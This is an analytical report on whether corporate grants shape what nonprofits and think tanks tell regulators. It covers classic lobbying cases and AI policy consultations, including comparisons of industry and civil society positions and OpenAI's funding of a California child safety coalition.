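Bertrand and colleagues describe two ways to read their results. In "comments for sale", the nonprofit changes what it tells the regulator in return for money. In "comments facilitation", the company finds nonprofits that already agree with it on a coming rule and gives them the means to comment. The second reading combines selection with an effect of money, because the grant changes who comments without changing anyone's opinion.

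The timing rules out the simplest form of selection, in which a company and a nonprofit just share the same outlook for all fourteen years, because their co-commenting would then not rise after a grant. But the timing can't rule out agreement that changes over time. A company might learn that an agency will propose a rule next year, look for nonprofits that are likely to dislike it, and send them money. The records would then show a grant followed by a co-comment, just as they would if the company had bought the comment.

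The researchers reply that this would take very precise targeting. A company would have to fund a nonprofit just when the two happened to agree more than usual, even within a narrow set of issues. Their argument relies on the finding that a pair's comments become more alike after a grant, which is the less certain of their results on nonprofits. They acknowledge in the working paper that they cannot rule out a change in nonprofits' preferences at the same time as the gifts arrive.

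Corporate grants probably lead to some comments that agencies would not otherwise have received. It is much less clear from the statistics whether the grants also change nonprofits' views.

Companies might also pay nonprofits to stay quiet, which is hard to detect because there is no record of comments that were never written. Bertrand and colleagues tested for this indirectly. They reasoned that if such payments were common, grants would reduce comments most among nonprofits that regularly write to a given agency, because their silence would be worth the most. Instead, grants were most strongly associated with more commenting among those nonprofits. This suggests that paying for silence is less common than paying for support, but it doesn't rule out that some companies do it.

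### Why a funded endorsement can mislead either way

An official who reads a nonprofit's comment needs to know how much to learn from it. Suppose a company claims that a rule would close half the small firms in an industry, and the official gives the claim even odds. An independent group that has studied the matter would endorse the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The group endorses it. By Bayes' rule, the official's new belief should be:

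(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

Suppose that the group depends on the company's money and would endorse the claim whether or not it was true. The probability of an endorsement is then 1 in both cases, and the calculation gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. The endorsement contains no information, so it should not change the official's estimate. An official who doesn't know about the grant will still raise their estimate to 73%.

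The same thing can happen when every group is honest. Suppose five nonprofits have each studied the claim, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, but none can afford to write to the agency. Three of them believe the claim and two do not. The company pays the three to comment. The official sees three endorsements and no objections, and takes them for three independent groups that chose to write:

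0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.512 / 0.539 ≈ 95%

If the official knew what all five thought, the two doubters would count as well:

(0.8³ × 0.2²) / (0.8³ × 0.2² + 0.3³ × 0.7²) ≈ 61%

Bertrand and colleagues think their results point to a problem even on the benign reading, in which no group has changed its mind or written anything it does not believe. An agency that doesn't know about the grant misreads the group's decision to comment, and ends up far too confident that the company's position has broad support.

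They do not claim this is always harmful. An official who knew that the company had paid every group that agreed with it could learn something from the other groups' silence. Opponents may also find their own funders. The example also treats a comment as only a vote for or against. If a comment contains data that the official can check, the data are equally useful whoever paid for them, and a grant that lets a small charity collect them may better inform the agency.

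### Cases where documents show more

Leaked papers, court filings and journalists' investigations sometimes reveal what the people involved intended, which statistics can't show. Bertrand and colleagues collected some of these cases. The cases are a poor guide to how often grants influence nonprofits, because a grant that doesn't affect a nonprofit's position rarely makes the news.

The clearest case of persuasion comes from Florida, where the utility Florida Power and Light was pressing state regulators in 2014 to weaken energy efficiency goals and restrict rooftop solar power. That year the company doubled its donations to the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and it gave the conference $225,000 in all. The conference filed comments copied word for word from the utility's lobbying materials. The regulators cited the comments in a ruling that cut the efficiency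 goals by 90%. The conference's director later said it was clear "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utilities.

This shows how the comments came about, but the regulators might have sided with the utility anyway. In 2019, the NAACP's national office published a warning to its local branches about the problem.

In another utility case, the recipient's earlier position is known. The leader of a Baptist church in Cleveland voiced concerns about a plan by the electricity company FirstEnergy, and members of the congregation marched against it. Shortly afterward, in 2016, the same leader was the lead signatory of a letter supporting the plan. The company's foundation gave the church $100,000 that year.

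Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million, officially with no strings attached, to a professional association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the gift it described the scientific evidence as "unclear". The gift may have changed the association's views, but Bertrand and colleagues concede in the working paper that even in this case the timing could be a coincidence.

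Companies sometimes want to hide their role in funding advocates. In a 2010 email about funding an outside advocate, an executive at the agrochemical company Monsanto wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background", to protect the credibility of the information. Accounts of the email differ. According to the journal article, the documents concerned grantees who would argue against a ban on the weedkiller Roundup, while Chicago Booth describes a plan to fund a group that would promote genetically modified technologies. The two are commercially linked, because Monsanto sold crops modified to tolerate Roundup's main ingredient.

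A leaked budget from the oil company Mobil's foundation, by contrast, shows the company supporting a scientist whose work already helped it, so it had no need to change his or her mind. For most of its grants in 1994, the foundation wrote a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil". It justified $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda partly by saying that a scientist's findings there were "generally quite supportive" of the oil industry and could influence regulation.

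Nonprofits have also supported companies on matters far from their own work. When the telephone company AT&T tried to buy its rival T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana and the gay rights organisation GLAAD were among the groups that wrote to the federal regulator in support. Neither mentioned that it had received money from AT&T's foundation. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the funding came to light. The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, pointed out that the merger fell through despite the support of a broad coalition of grantees.

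Corporate funding may also pressure nonprofits to keep quiet. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several places but stopped in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. The St. Louis branch of the NAACP lost its funding from the coal company Peabody after criticising coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When asked about the grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Nonprofits that have seen this happen to another group may avoid criticising their funders without being told to.

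Research on patient groups and drug companies is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*, a 2024 article, cites a systematic review that found four studies on funding and patient organisations' positions on controversial issues. Industry-funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. The article adds that this is perhaps unsurprising, because companies prefer to fund groups that already fit their priorities.

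Funding ties are easier to find in Canada, where patient groups that advise on which medicines public drug plans should pay for declare their conflicts of interest in their submissions. *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) used these declarations to compare groups funded by the maker of a drug with groups that had no such tie.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

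The study covers only grants from corporate foundations, so a nonprofit that a company supported in any other way would appear to have no tie to it. This probably makes the estimates too low, because some of the cases counted as unfunded were actually funded. The study also leaves out trade associations.

The companies in the sample are among the largest in the United States, and older and larger companies are more likely to have a foundation. The data end in 2016, so most of today's frontier labs are too young to appear. OpenAI began in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Google and Microsoft were already large by then, but the rules they commented on came before the present debate about AI.

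Bertrand and colleagues studied rulemaking, whereas many AI consultations are requests for information. The first two methods could work for these requests, since they need only grants and comments, but there would often be no discussion of a final rule to compare with the comments. The researchers have published their data and code, so others could rerun the analysis or extend it to newer dockets.

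The study found a stronger link between grants and co-commenting in concentrated industries, which suggests the link could be stronger in AI, where only a few companies develop frontier models. But grants seemed to make less difference to whether nonprofits that specialise in research or policy commented. That result was marginally significant at best, but it matters here because these groups comment more than others and are prominent in AI consultations. A think tank that already comments on every major AI docket can hardly comment more often, so any effect of funding would have to show up in what it writes.

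## How do companies, trade groups and nonprofits differ in what they ask for on AI?

Researchers who compare positions on AI have mostly sorted organisations by type, not by funder. They find that companies and trade associations ask for lighter and more voluntary rules than nonprofits and universities. In the best data, from Europe, the gap is moderate, and companies on average still rated binding rules as important. Companies also disagree with each other about copyright, open models and safety testing, often in line with what each sells.

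### The European questionnaire of 2020

The European Commission put the same questions to everyone who answered its White Paper consultation, which let Tallberg and colleagues measure how companies, trade groups and nonprofits differ. Respondents rated six concerns about AI from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The concerns were that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for injured people to get compensation, or be inaccurate. Respondents used the same scale to rate six possible legal requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules.

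The researchers averaged each organisation's answers into one score for concern and one for strictness. They then used regression to estimate the typical score for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Submissions | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
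| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses scored 0.68 points lower than NGOs on concern and 0.54 points lower on strictness. These differences are too large to be explained by chance, but the groups do not divide into those that want rules and those that want none.

The scale probably understates the disagreement, because most NGOs were already close to 5 and had no way to show that they wanted more. A high rating also doesn't show how an organisation thinks a rule should work. For example, a company could call human oversight very important and still lobby for a definition that lets one employee supervise a thousand automated decisions an hour.

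The gap between businesses and academics varied by question. Businesses were 0.55 points less keen on mandatory human oversight, but only 0.23 points less keen on having to provide information about a system's purpose. They may have wanted to avoid costs, since oversight means paying staff for as long as the system runs, while a description is cheap to write. The researchers did not test this explanation.

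The written comments differed in the same way. The European branch of a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, a Brussels nonprofit that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to check compliance.

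Technology companies averaged 4.06 on strictness, against 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be chance. If financial stakes alone explained the answers, technology companies should have been the most hostile to strict rules. They seemed less worried about AI, by about 0.4 points, but the sample had few technology businesses, so this estimate is uncertain too.

Organisation type explained 19% of the variation in concern and 18% of the variation in strictness. Most of the disagreement was therefore between organisations of the same type. Funding could explain why two NGOs answered differently, but so could their missions, their expertise or the views of whoever filled in the form.

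Tallberg and colleagues also expected a wider gap in countries with a strong commercial AI sector, where companies have more to gain from a permissive market and other groups have seen more of the technology's problems. They measured the sector with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which covers things like investment and the number of AI start-ups. Their estimates imply:

gap in concern = 0.30 + 0.06 × index

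At the bottom of the 0-to-10 index, businesses would score about 4.1 and other organisations 4.4. At the top, the scores would be 3.8 and 4.7, which triples the gap. Half of the widening comes from other organisations being more worried and half from businesses being more relaxed. The estimated slope for strictness was the same size but not statistically significant at the 5% level, although the researchers treat both predictions as supported.

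The main sample leaves out 119 responses from outside the EU but includes foreign companies that gave a European address, so the Japanese company Fujitsu counts as Belgian. This weakens the comparison between countries, because a multinational's views may have little to do with the AI sector around its Brussels office. The overall gap between business and other respondents seems more reliable, because it barely changed when the researchers added the responses from outside the EU or left out every organisation based in Belgium.

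### Working out positions from written comments

The White House consultation on the AI Action Plan had no rating scales, so researchers have had to work out respondents' positions from their prose. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 responses: 16 from large technology companies, 5 from smaller ones, 4 from venture capital (investors in start-ups), 6 from industry associations, 3 from companies in other industries, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They then used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to assign each of the 10,068 published responses up to two of six outlooks.

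| Outlook | Main aim | Examples from the close reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Fast development with few rules | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fair and transparent systems, mostly through voluntary practice | Microsoft, IBM, Intel |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | IBM, Meta |
| Safety advocate | Preventing catastrophic harm from advanced models | Anthropic, Intel |
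| Public interest AI | Civil rights, equal treatment and redress | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon |

The differences are clearest in the close reading, where many companies asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. Google, for example, wanted to avoid "a fragmented regulatory environment that would slow the development of AI". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed instead to state legislatures that were already dealing with questions of fairness. The Leadership Conference wanted legally enforceable audits for bias, a subject that companies rarely raised.

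The automated labels are harder to interpret. Before the full run, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of commenter about 99% of the time and on the outlook about 85% of the time. Both models could still be wrong where they agreed, and the researchers had no statements from the commenters to check the labels against.

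The 2020 European consultation allowed such a check because many organisations both answered the questionnaire and wrote a text. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model score 348 of these texts for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs gave almost identical scores, but the scores barely correlated with the same organisations' questionnaire answers on safety (0.03) and rights (0.18), where 1 would be a perfect match.

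The mismatch also depended on the type of organisation. On a standardised scale, trade associations' texts scored one point higher than their questionnaire answers, while public authorities' texts scored 0.7 points lower. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not conclude that the associations were insincere. They prompted the model to judge whether a text talked about safety risks, whereas respondents to the questionnaire reported how concerned they were. An association that thinks a safety rule is badly drafted has to discuss safety at length to explain why. A model could easily score that as worry about AI, which would make industry look closer to NGOs than it is.

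This does not prove that the Action Plan labels are wrong, since they came from another model and a much more detailed prompt. But that prompt has its own weakness, because it instructed Gemini to apply the label "national security hawk" to comments that stressed American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance in AI, and commenters adopted its language. Anthropic (2025) opened its response by supporting the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance", and OpenAI (2025) began with a quotation from the president's executive order. Some commenters labelled as hawks may have used this language only out of politeness to the White House.

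For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to analyse the 721 Action Plan responses sent by organisations. It extracted 4,784 recommendations, tagged them by topic and sorted the organisations into ten types. Industry associations and frontier labs concentrated on infrastructure and deregulation, and the labs tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Advocacy groups concentrated on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property, while think tanks concentrated on security and export controls.

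Topics are easier to classify than outlooks, but they don't show which side an organisation took. IFP counted 194 recommendations on export controls. Most were for stricter or more effective controls, but many were for lighter ones. Averages for a type of organisation can also hide differences between its members. Frontier labs as a group tended to avoid the subject of risk, but Anthropic's response has a long section on how the government should test models for dangerous capabilities.

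An earlier American consultation shows a similar divide. In 2023 NTIA asked how to hold AI developers accountable, for instance through audits. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an analysis by the AI company Imbue, covers about 1,450 of the comments, including 52 from companies, 31 from industry groups, 76 from nonprofits and 27 from academic groups. Companies and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation. The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson, for example, preferred a "find-and-fix" approach to "find-and-fine". Nonprofits and academics more often wanted enforceable legal standards, though Imbue noted an exception for nonprofits and research groups whose purpose is to limit government. Imbue did not count how many commenters took each side, so its analysis supports the direction of the European result but not its size.

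Companies and nonprofits both praised the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Imbue found that 27 companies and 32 nonprofits mentioned the framework or similar standards in their comments, always favourably. The framework is voluntary, so a company could support it as an alternative to legislation, while a nonprofit could support it as a first step towards a law.

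### Europe's simplification package

The same disagreement appears in the EU's recent consultations on simplifying its digital laws. The Commission asked for evidence in autumn 2025 and that November proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would, among other things, delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. European AI Forum argued on behalf of start-ups in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) that overlapping laws created "disproportionate challenges" for small companies. Liberties, a civil liberties group, wanted the Commission to reject "out of hand" calls to "stop the clock" on the AI Act (*Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*, 2025). EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, also objected to the procedure, citing very short consultation periods and "reality checks" aimed at industry.

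A second consultation, the digital fitness check, closed in March 2026. Pliauškaitė (2026), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, reports just under 200 submissions, more than 60% from industry. Companies and their associations thought the Omnibus did too little, and some wanted a moratorium on new digital laws. Consumer groups and some public bodies thought it might already do too much, and blamed poor enforcement for problems that industry attributed to the laws. Pliauškaitė summarizes the submissions but does not score them as Tallberg and colleagues did, so the summary cannot show whether the gap has grown since 2020.

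Trade associations made very similar requests after the proposal came out. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DigitalEurope, an association of technology companies, called a delay to the high-risk rules necessary and objected to bundling the delay with other amendments. A week later, BDI (2026), the federation of German industries, also asked for a separate decision on the timetable. Large companies often pay into several associations, so an official who receives matching letters can't assume the associations have separate members.

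### Where companies disagree

Carvão and colleagues divide large technology companies into two camps. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly argued for speed, while older suppliers of business technology, such as IBM, Microsoft and Intel, wrote more about trust, documentation and testing. The older suppliers' emphasis probably reflects their customers, since a bank or hospital is unlikely to buy a system it cannot defend to its own regulator. Microsoft told the White House that adoption depends partly on "trust in how technology itself performs".

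The two camps differ less in what they asked for. IBM wanted voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory outside audits, and Microsoft backed NIST's voluntary framework. Venture capital firms opposed regulation most strongly. True Ventures called mandatory algorithm assessments a "gut punch to startups".

The trade associations were closer to the established companies than to the investors. The Business Software Alliance asked for "one, harmonized, flexible, and workable standard for AI governance". The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, supported targeted export controls but warned that "excessively burdensome requirements" could put American companies at a disadvantage. The wording may be broad because an association needs requests that all its paying members can accept.

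Frontier labs disagreed openly about safety rules. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the government work with AI companies "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and protect those that took part from state laws on the security of frontier models. Anthropic had written a week earlier that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". It wanted the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence first, so it did not ask for an immediate mandate. Anthropic also asked the administration to preserve the federal AI Safety Institute, while OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it.

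Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about US export controls. Under the rules at the time, countries in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted to lower that limit to reduce smuggling, and to control exports of the less powerful H20 chip that Nvidia sold to China. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the most trusted tier and remove caps on how much computing power each country could buy, while continuing to exclude China.

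Anthropic recommended restricting exports of certain model weights, but Meta told the same consultation that controls on open weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests". Meta had built its AI strategy on giving weights away, while Anthropic sold access to models whose weights it kept private. Each company's position would therefore have hurt its own business less than the other's.

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's position on testing less fully, because a testing requirement would bind Anthropic too. A sceptic could answer that the company already ran such tests, so a mandate would burden it less than it would a rival that did not. The filings don't show a company's motive, because a sincere worry about dangerous models and a wish to burden competitors could both lead to the same request.

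Anthropic and OpenAI, which would both need enormous amounts of electricity, agreed that it was important. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. In a further filing in October, OpenAI (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset".

Copyright divides companies differently. In its March filing, OpenAI asked the government to preserve "American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material" and called this the "freedom to learn". Publishers and film studios own much of that material and could charge for licences to use it, so a broad right to train without permission would cost them money. Just Security, a law and policy site, compared OpenAI and Google with other Action Plan respondents, including the News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers.

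IFP found that about 95% of individuals' submissions to the White House also discussed copyright, and many were concerned with the effect on artists. Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that 21% of individual commenters in the 2023 NTIA consultation described themselves as artists, while artists make up 1.6% of the American workforce.

A study that compares business with everyone else misses the conflict over copyright between AI developers and the publishers whose work they want to use. The six requirements in the European questionnaire did not include copyright. A single business score on copyright would average the two groups and could suggest a moderate position that hardly any company holds.

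### What the type of organisation reveals about money

Readers can't learn about funding from these studies without knowing who counts as industry. In the full count of Action Plan responses, Carvão and colleagues told Gemini to put "all trade associations or councils, regardless of the industry they represent" under civil society. That category also included private individuals, governments, media outlets and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan and Boeing. A film studio would presumably have been put there too. The researchers kept industry associations separate in their close reading, so the problem affects only the full count.

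Counting trade associations as civil society can make the gap between companies and other groups look smaller than it is. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 90% of technology companies oppose mandatory audits. A researcher compares them with 100 "civil society" groups, of which 70 are charities and universities and 30 are trade associations. If 20% of the charities and universities oppose audits (14 groups), and the associations oppose them as often as their members do (27 groups), then 41 of the 100 groups oppose audits. The researcher reports a gap of 49 percentage points between companies and civil society (90 − 41), but the gap between companies and the charities and universities is 70 points (90 − 20).

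When associations hold the same views as companies, the general rule is:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of trade associations)

With no associations in the group, the gap keeps its full size. With 30%, it shrinks by 30%.

Trade associations are common enough that grouping them with nonprofits can distort comparisons with companies. They sent 30 of the 136 business submissions that Aaronson and Moreno counted in Australia. In the NTIA consultation that Imbue analysed, the 31 industry groups would make up 23% of a category that combined them with nonprofits and academics. If the industry groups took the same positions as companies, a true gap of 70 points between companies and the nonprofits and academics would then appear as 54 points.

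In the Action Plan data, however, individuals distort the civil society category more than trade associations do. Carvão and colleagues classed 9,318 comments as civil society, 249 as smaller technology companies and investors, and 16 as large technology companies. IFP attributed only 721 of the responses to organisations. Even if every organisation outside the technology categories were a trade association, that would be roughly 450 comments, or 5% of the civil society total. The chart of civil society outlooks therefore mostly reflects the views of private citizens, many of them upset about copyright, and shows very little about charities or think tanks. Carvão and colleagues' released data tags trade groups separately, so anyone can redo the count with the associations moved to industry and the individuals removed.

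Some organisations are hard to classify under any scheme. The Frontier Model Forum (*FMF Response*, 2025) describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit", and its members are companies that develop frontier models. It could be classed as a nonprofit by its legal form or as a trade association by its income. Carvão and colleagues classed the AI Alliance, which urged the government to use open-source models, as an industry association in their close reading, but it would count as civil society under their prompt.

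Even a perfect classification of organisations by type would miss most funding ties, because a charity counts as a charity whoever funds it. If corporate money led charities to side with their donors, the measured gap between nonprofits and companies would shrink. A small gap could therefore mean that the two groups broadly agree, or that corporate funding has changed what nonprofits ask for. Telling these apart requires looking up the donors of particular think tanks and charities.

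The people who produced these studies have ties to industry or policy advocacy. Paulo Carvão spent three decades at IBM, advises technology start-ups and invests venture capital. Mizuki Yashiro has worked with several investment funds, and Shaurya Jeloka has worked at Amazon Robotics. They disclose these ties in their paper, which covers IBM, Amazon and venture capital firms. The paper describes IBM as making "a particularly strong case" for open models. IFP, a think tank that campaigns on technology policy, chose to describe in detail the topics that overlapped with its own interests.

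Imbue had the most direct stake, because it had filed a comment in the NTIA consultation it analysed. Of the twenty companies that used the phrase "risk-based" about regulation, only Imbue opposed the approach. Its analysis concluded that risk-based regulation favours corporate interests, which was close to what it had told NTIA. Imbue mentions its position in a footnote and has published its dataset, so a reader who suspects bias can sort the comments again.

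## Do think tanks and advocacy groups take their funders' side on AI?

Nobody appears to have published a study that links funding records to positions across a large number of AI submissions. The evidence consists of individual cases, and journalists or campaign groups picked most of them because an organisation had sided with its funder. These cases show technology companies funding groups that argue for what the companies want, often without the groups mentioning the funding. They rarely show whether the money changed anyone's mind.

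The closest thing to a systematic study is an analysis of news articles published around large global AI events. Researchers at four universities identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in the articles, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The study catalogues methods, but it can't show how often funded groups agree with their funders, because a think tank that quietly disagreed with a donor would probably not have made the news.

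### What a fair comparison would take

The White House consultation on the AI Action Plan would be a good source for the missing study because the responses are public, IFP has extracted the recommendations of 721 organisations, and many of those organisations publish at least some of their funders. A researcher could start with three disputed questions: whether federal law should override state AI laws, whether developers may train on copyright works without permission, and whether safety testing of advanced models should be mandatory. OpenAI wanted protection from state laws for labs that worked with the government, a right to train on copyright works, and voluntary testing. A think tank that simply followed OpenAI would take the same three positions.

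The questions have to be this specific. Public Knowledge's *2025 Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Comments* (2025), a summary by a Washington technology policy group, describes proposals for "a competitive and innovative AI industry". Every company in the docket could endorse that, so it would not be evidence that the group agrees with any particular one.

Most groups also have several funders, who may disagree. ITIF, a Washington think tank, lists Anthropic as a supporter, and *Innovation or irrelevance*, part of a series on technology lobbying by the Dutch research group SOMO, names Meta as another. The two companies disagreed about export controls on model weights, so any position ITIF takes on those controls is likely to conflict with the view of one of them.

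If a group has enough funders, a researcher can nearly always find one who agrees with it. Suppose there are five, each independently as likely to favour a rule as to oppose it. A group that chose its position by tossing a coin would match at least one of them 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Technology companies don't decide independently, so the true figure would be lower, but the researcher still needs to decide how to combine the funders' positions before looking at the answers. Weighting them by how much each funder gave would be sensible, but lists like ITIF's don't give the exact amounts needed to do so.

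Foundations pose a different problem because they may never have taken a public position on the question. CDT, the digital rights group, gets more than half of its income from foundations, and the Packard Foundation's grants to it were for general support. If Packard has no view on state AI laws, researchers can't compare CDT's view with it.

Finally, the study would need many groups without funding ties, to show how much agreement occurs anyway. Suppose 60% of unfunded groups agree with the technology companies on a question and 75% of funded groups do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a researcher would need in each category roughly:

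n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

The docket might contain just enough suitable organisations to reach 300, though many of the 721 are companies. Reading the filings of six or eight hand-picked think tanks, however carefully, could not settle whether such groups take their funders' side.

### OpenAI and the child safety coalition

The best-documented AI case comes from a California ballot campaign, not a consultation. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a child safety bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The governor vetoed the bill in October 2025. OpenAI and Common Sense then backed competing ballot initiatives, which they merged the following January into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would require companies to check users'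 ages, give parents more control and stop advertising aimed at children (Common Sense Media, 2026).

A committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition sought endorsements from other groups. Around the start of April 2026, the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported that OpenAI had fully funded the coalition and that people at some of the groups involved had not known. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI…* retold the story and quoted an unnamed nonprofit leader who called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading".

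The fullest retelling is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026), published on the blog of a company that sells virtual private networks. The company has its own interest in the subject, because people use these networks to get round age checks. By this account, the coalition's February emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the fine print of an attached flyer. The March emails asked groups to endorse general child safety principles, and the fine print naming OpenAI was gone. Two of the 14 organisations the coalition listed as members resigned after learning of OpenAI's role. A third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called.

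OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a public California campaign finance form signed on 22 January, supports the central claim. It gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. The form doesn't show how much OpenAI gave or whether anyone else contributed. Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the Act.

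The form also makes the charge of secrecy less clear-cut, because anyone who searched California's campaign records could have found the sponsor's name almost two months before the coalition's public launch on 17 March. But a small charity that gets a friendly email about child safety has little reason to search those records.

A headline in Futurism, a technology news site, is not supported by its article: *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*. The article, by Wilkins, is about child safety organisations and describes no research and no payments to them. OpenAI paid for the coalition that asked for their support.

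OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions before publication. Two months later, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use "tactics like astroturfing", which means presenting a paid campaign as a grassroots movement. OpenAI also said that it has given nothing to super PACs and will make its case "in our own name". The statement does not mention the coalition, and a ballot measure committee is not a super PAC, so the denial does not address the California reports.

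The episode is little evidence of whether funding changes groups' views, because the endorsing groups received none and presumably agreed with the principles they signed. The resignations show that some of them cared who was behind the request. Most of the 14 did not resign, perhaps because they supported the initiative whoever paid for the campaign. Other organisations opposed it openly. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. A legislator who saw only the coalition's list would not have learned how divided child safety groups were.

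### Technology-funded think tanks in Brussels

European campaigners have gathered much more material on think tanks, but most of it concerns older digital laws. In *The Lobby Network*, a 2021 study of EU lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, described a wide network of think tanks and other third parties that amplified tech companies' message. In 2024, they and SOMO tested this claim on a specific event.

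In March 2024, the European Commission held a series of workshops on the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on very large platforms, or "gatekeepers", such as Google and Amazon. People who registered had to say whether they had any affiliation with a gatekeeper. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) compared their answers with lobbying registers, membership lists and other funding sources. Eight of the nine think tanks that attended received money from large technology companies, and none of their staff disclosed it.

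Two of these think tanks, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership and the Centre on Regulation in Europe, each had funding from all six gatekeepers that the workshops covered. Trade associations were no more open about their funding. Chamber of Progress, an American association funded by Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Alphabet and Meta, attended Apple's workshop without disclosing that funding. Some omissions may be honest mistakes, because participants may have taken "affiliation" to mean employment, but an association that exists to represent these companies can hardly have misunderstood the question.

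In the clearest example, a scholar from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank based in Portland, Oregon, asked Amazon's staff at the meeting whether complying with the law was costly, and they gladly answered. Nobody mentioned that Amazon funds ICLE. Amazon and Meta both tell their investors that they fund ICLE, though Corporate Europe Observatory does not give the amounts. It also found that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, gave ICLE $100,000 in 2022 to study the regulation of online advertising, about 2% of ICLE's revenue that year. Corporate Europe Observatory describes ICLE's researchers as sceptical of the law but not entirely opposed to it.

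ACT | The App Association depends far more on one company. It presents itself as the voice of small app developers, but it confirmed in 2023 that Apple supplies half of its $13.5 million budget. Like Apple, ACT has argued that alternative app stores could harm security and consumer trust. Former employees told Bloomberg that Apple plays a dominant behind-the-scenes role in ACT's positions. ACT told SOMO that any suggestion that sponsors have input into its positions was "false and misleading", and blamed one former employee who it said had been paid to make accusations. SOMO points out that Bloomberg's article refers to four former employees. Their testimony is the closest the Brussels material comes to direct evidence of persuasion, but it concerns a trade association, whose members might expect it to follow its funders.

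SOMO reports that the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, claimed the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. This fitted the companies' argument that regulation would damage Europe's competitiveness. ITIF told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without money from technology companies, and that it had criticised major technology companies and backed reforms they disliked. It called the suggestion that funding explains its analysis "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense".

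SOMO answers that each organisation may believe its own analysis, but that companies fund it because the analysis will generally support them. ITIF and SOMO could therefore both be right. ITIF might write the same report with other donors, if it could find them, and technology companies' money might still be why it can afford to write so many.

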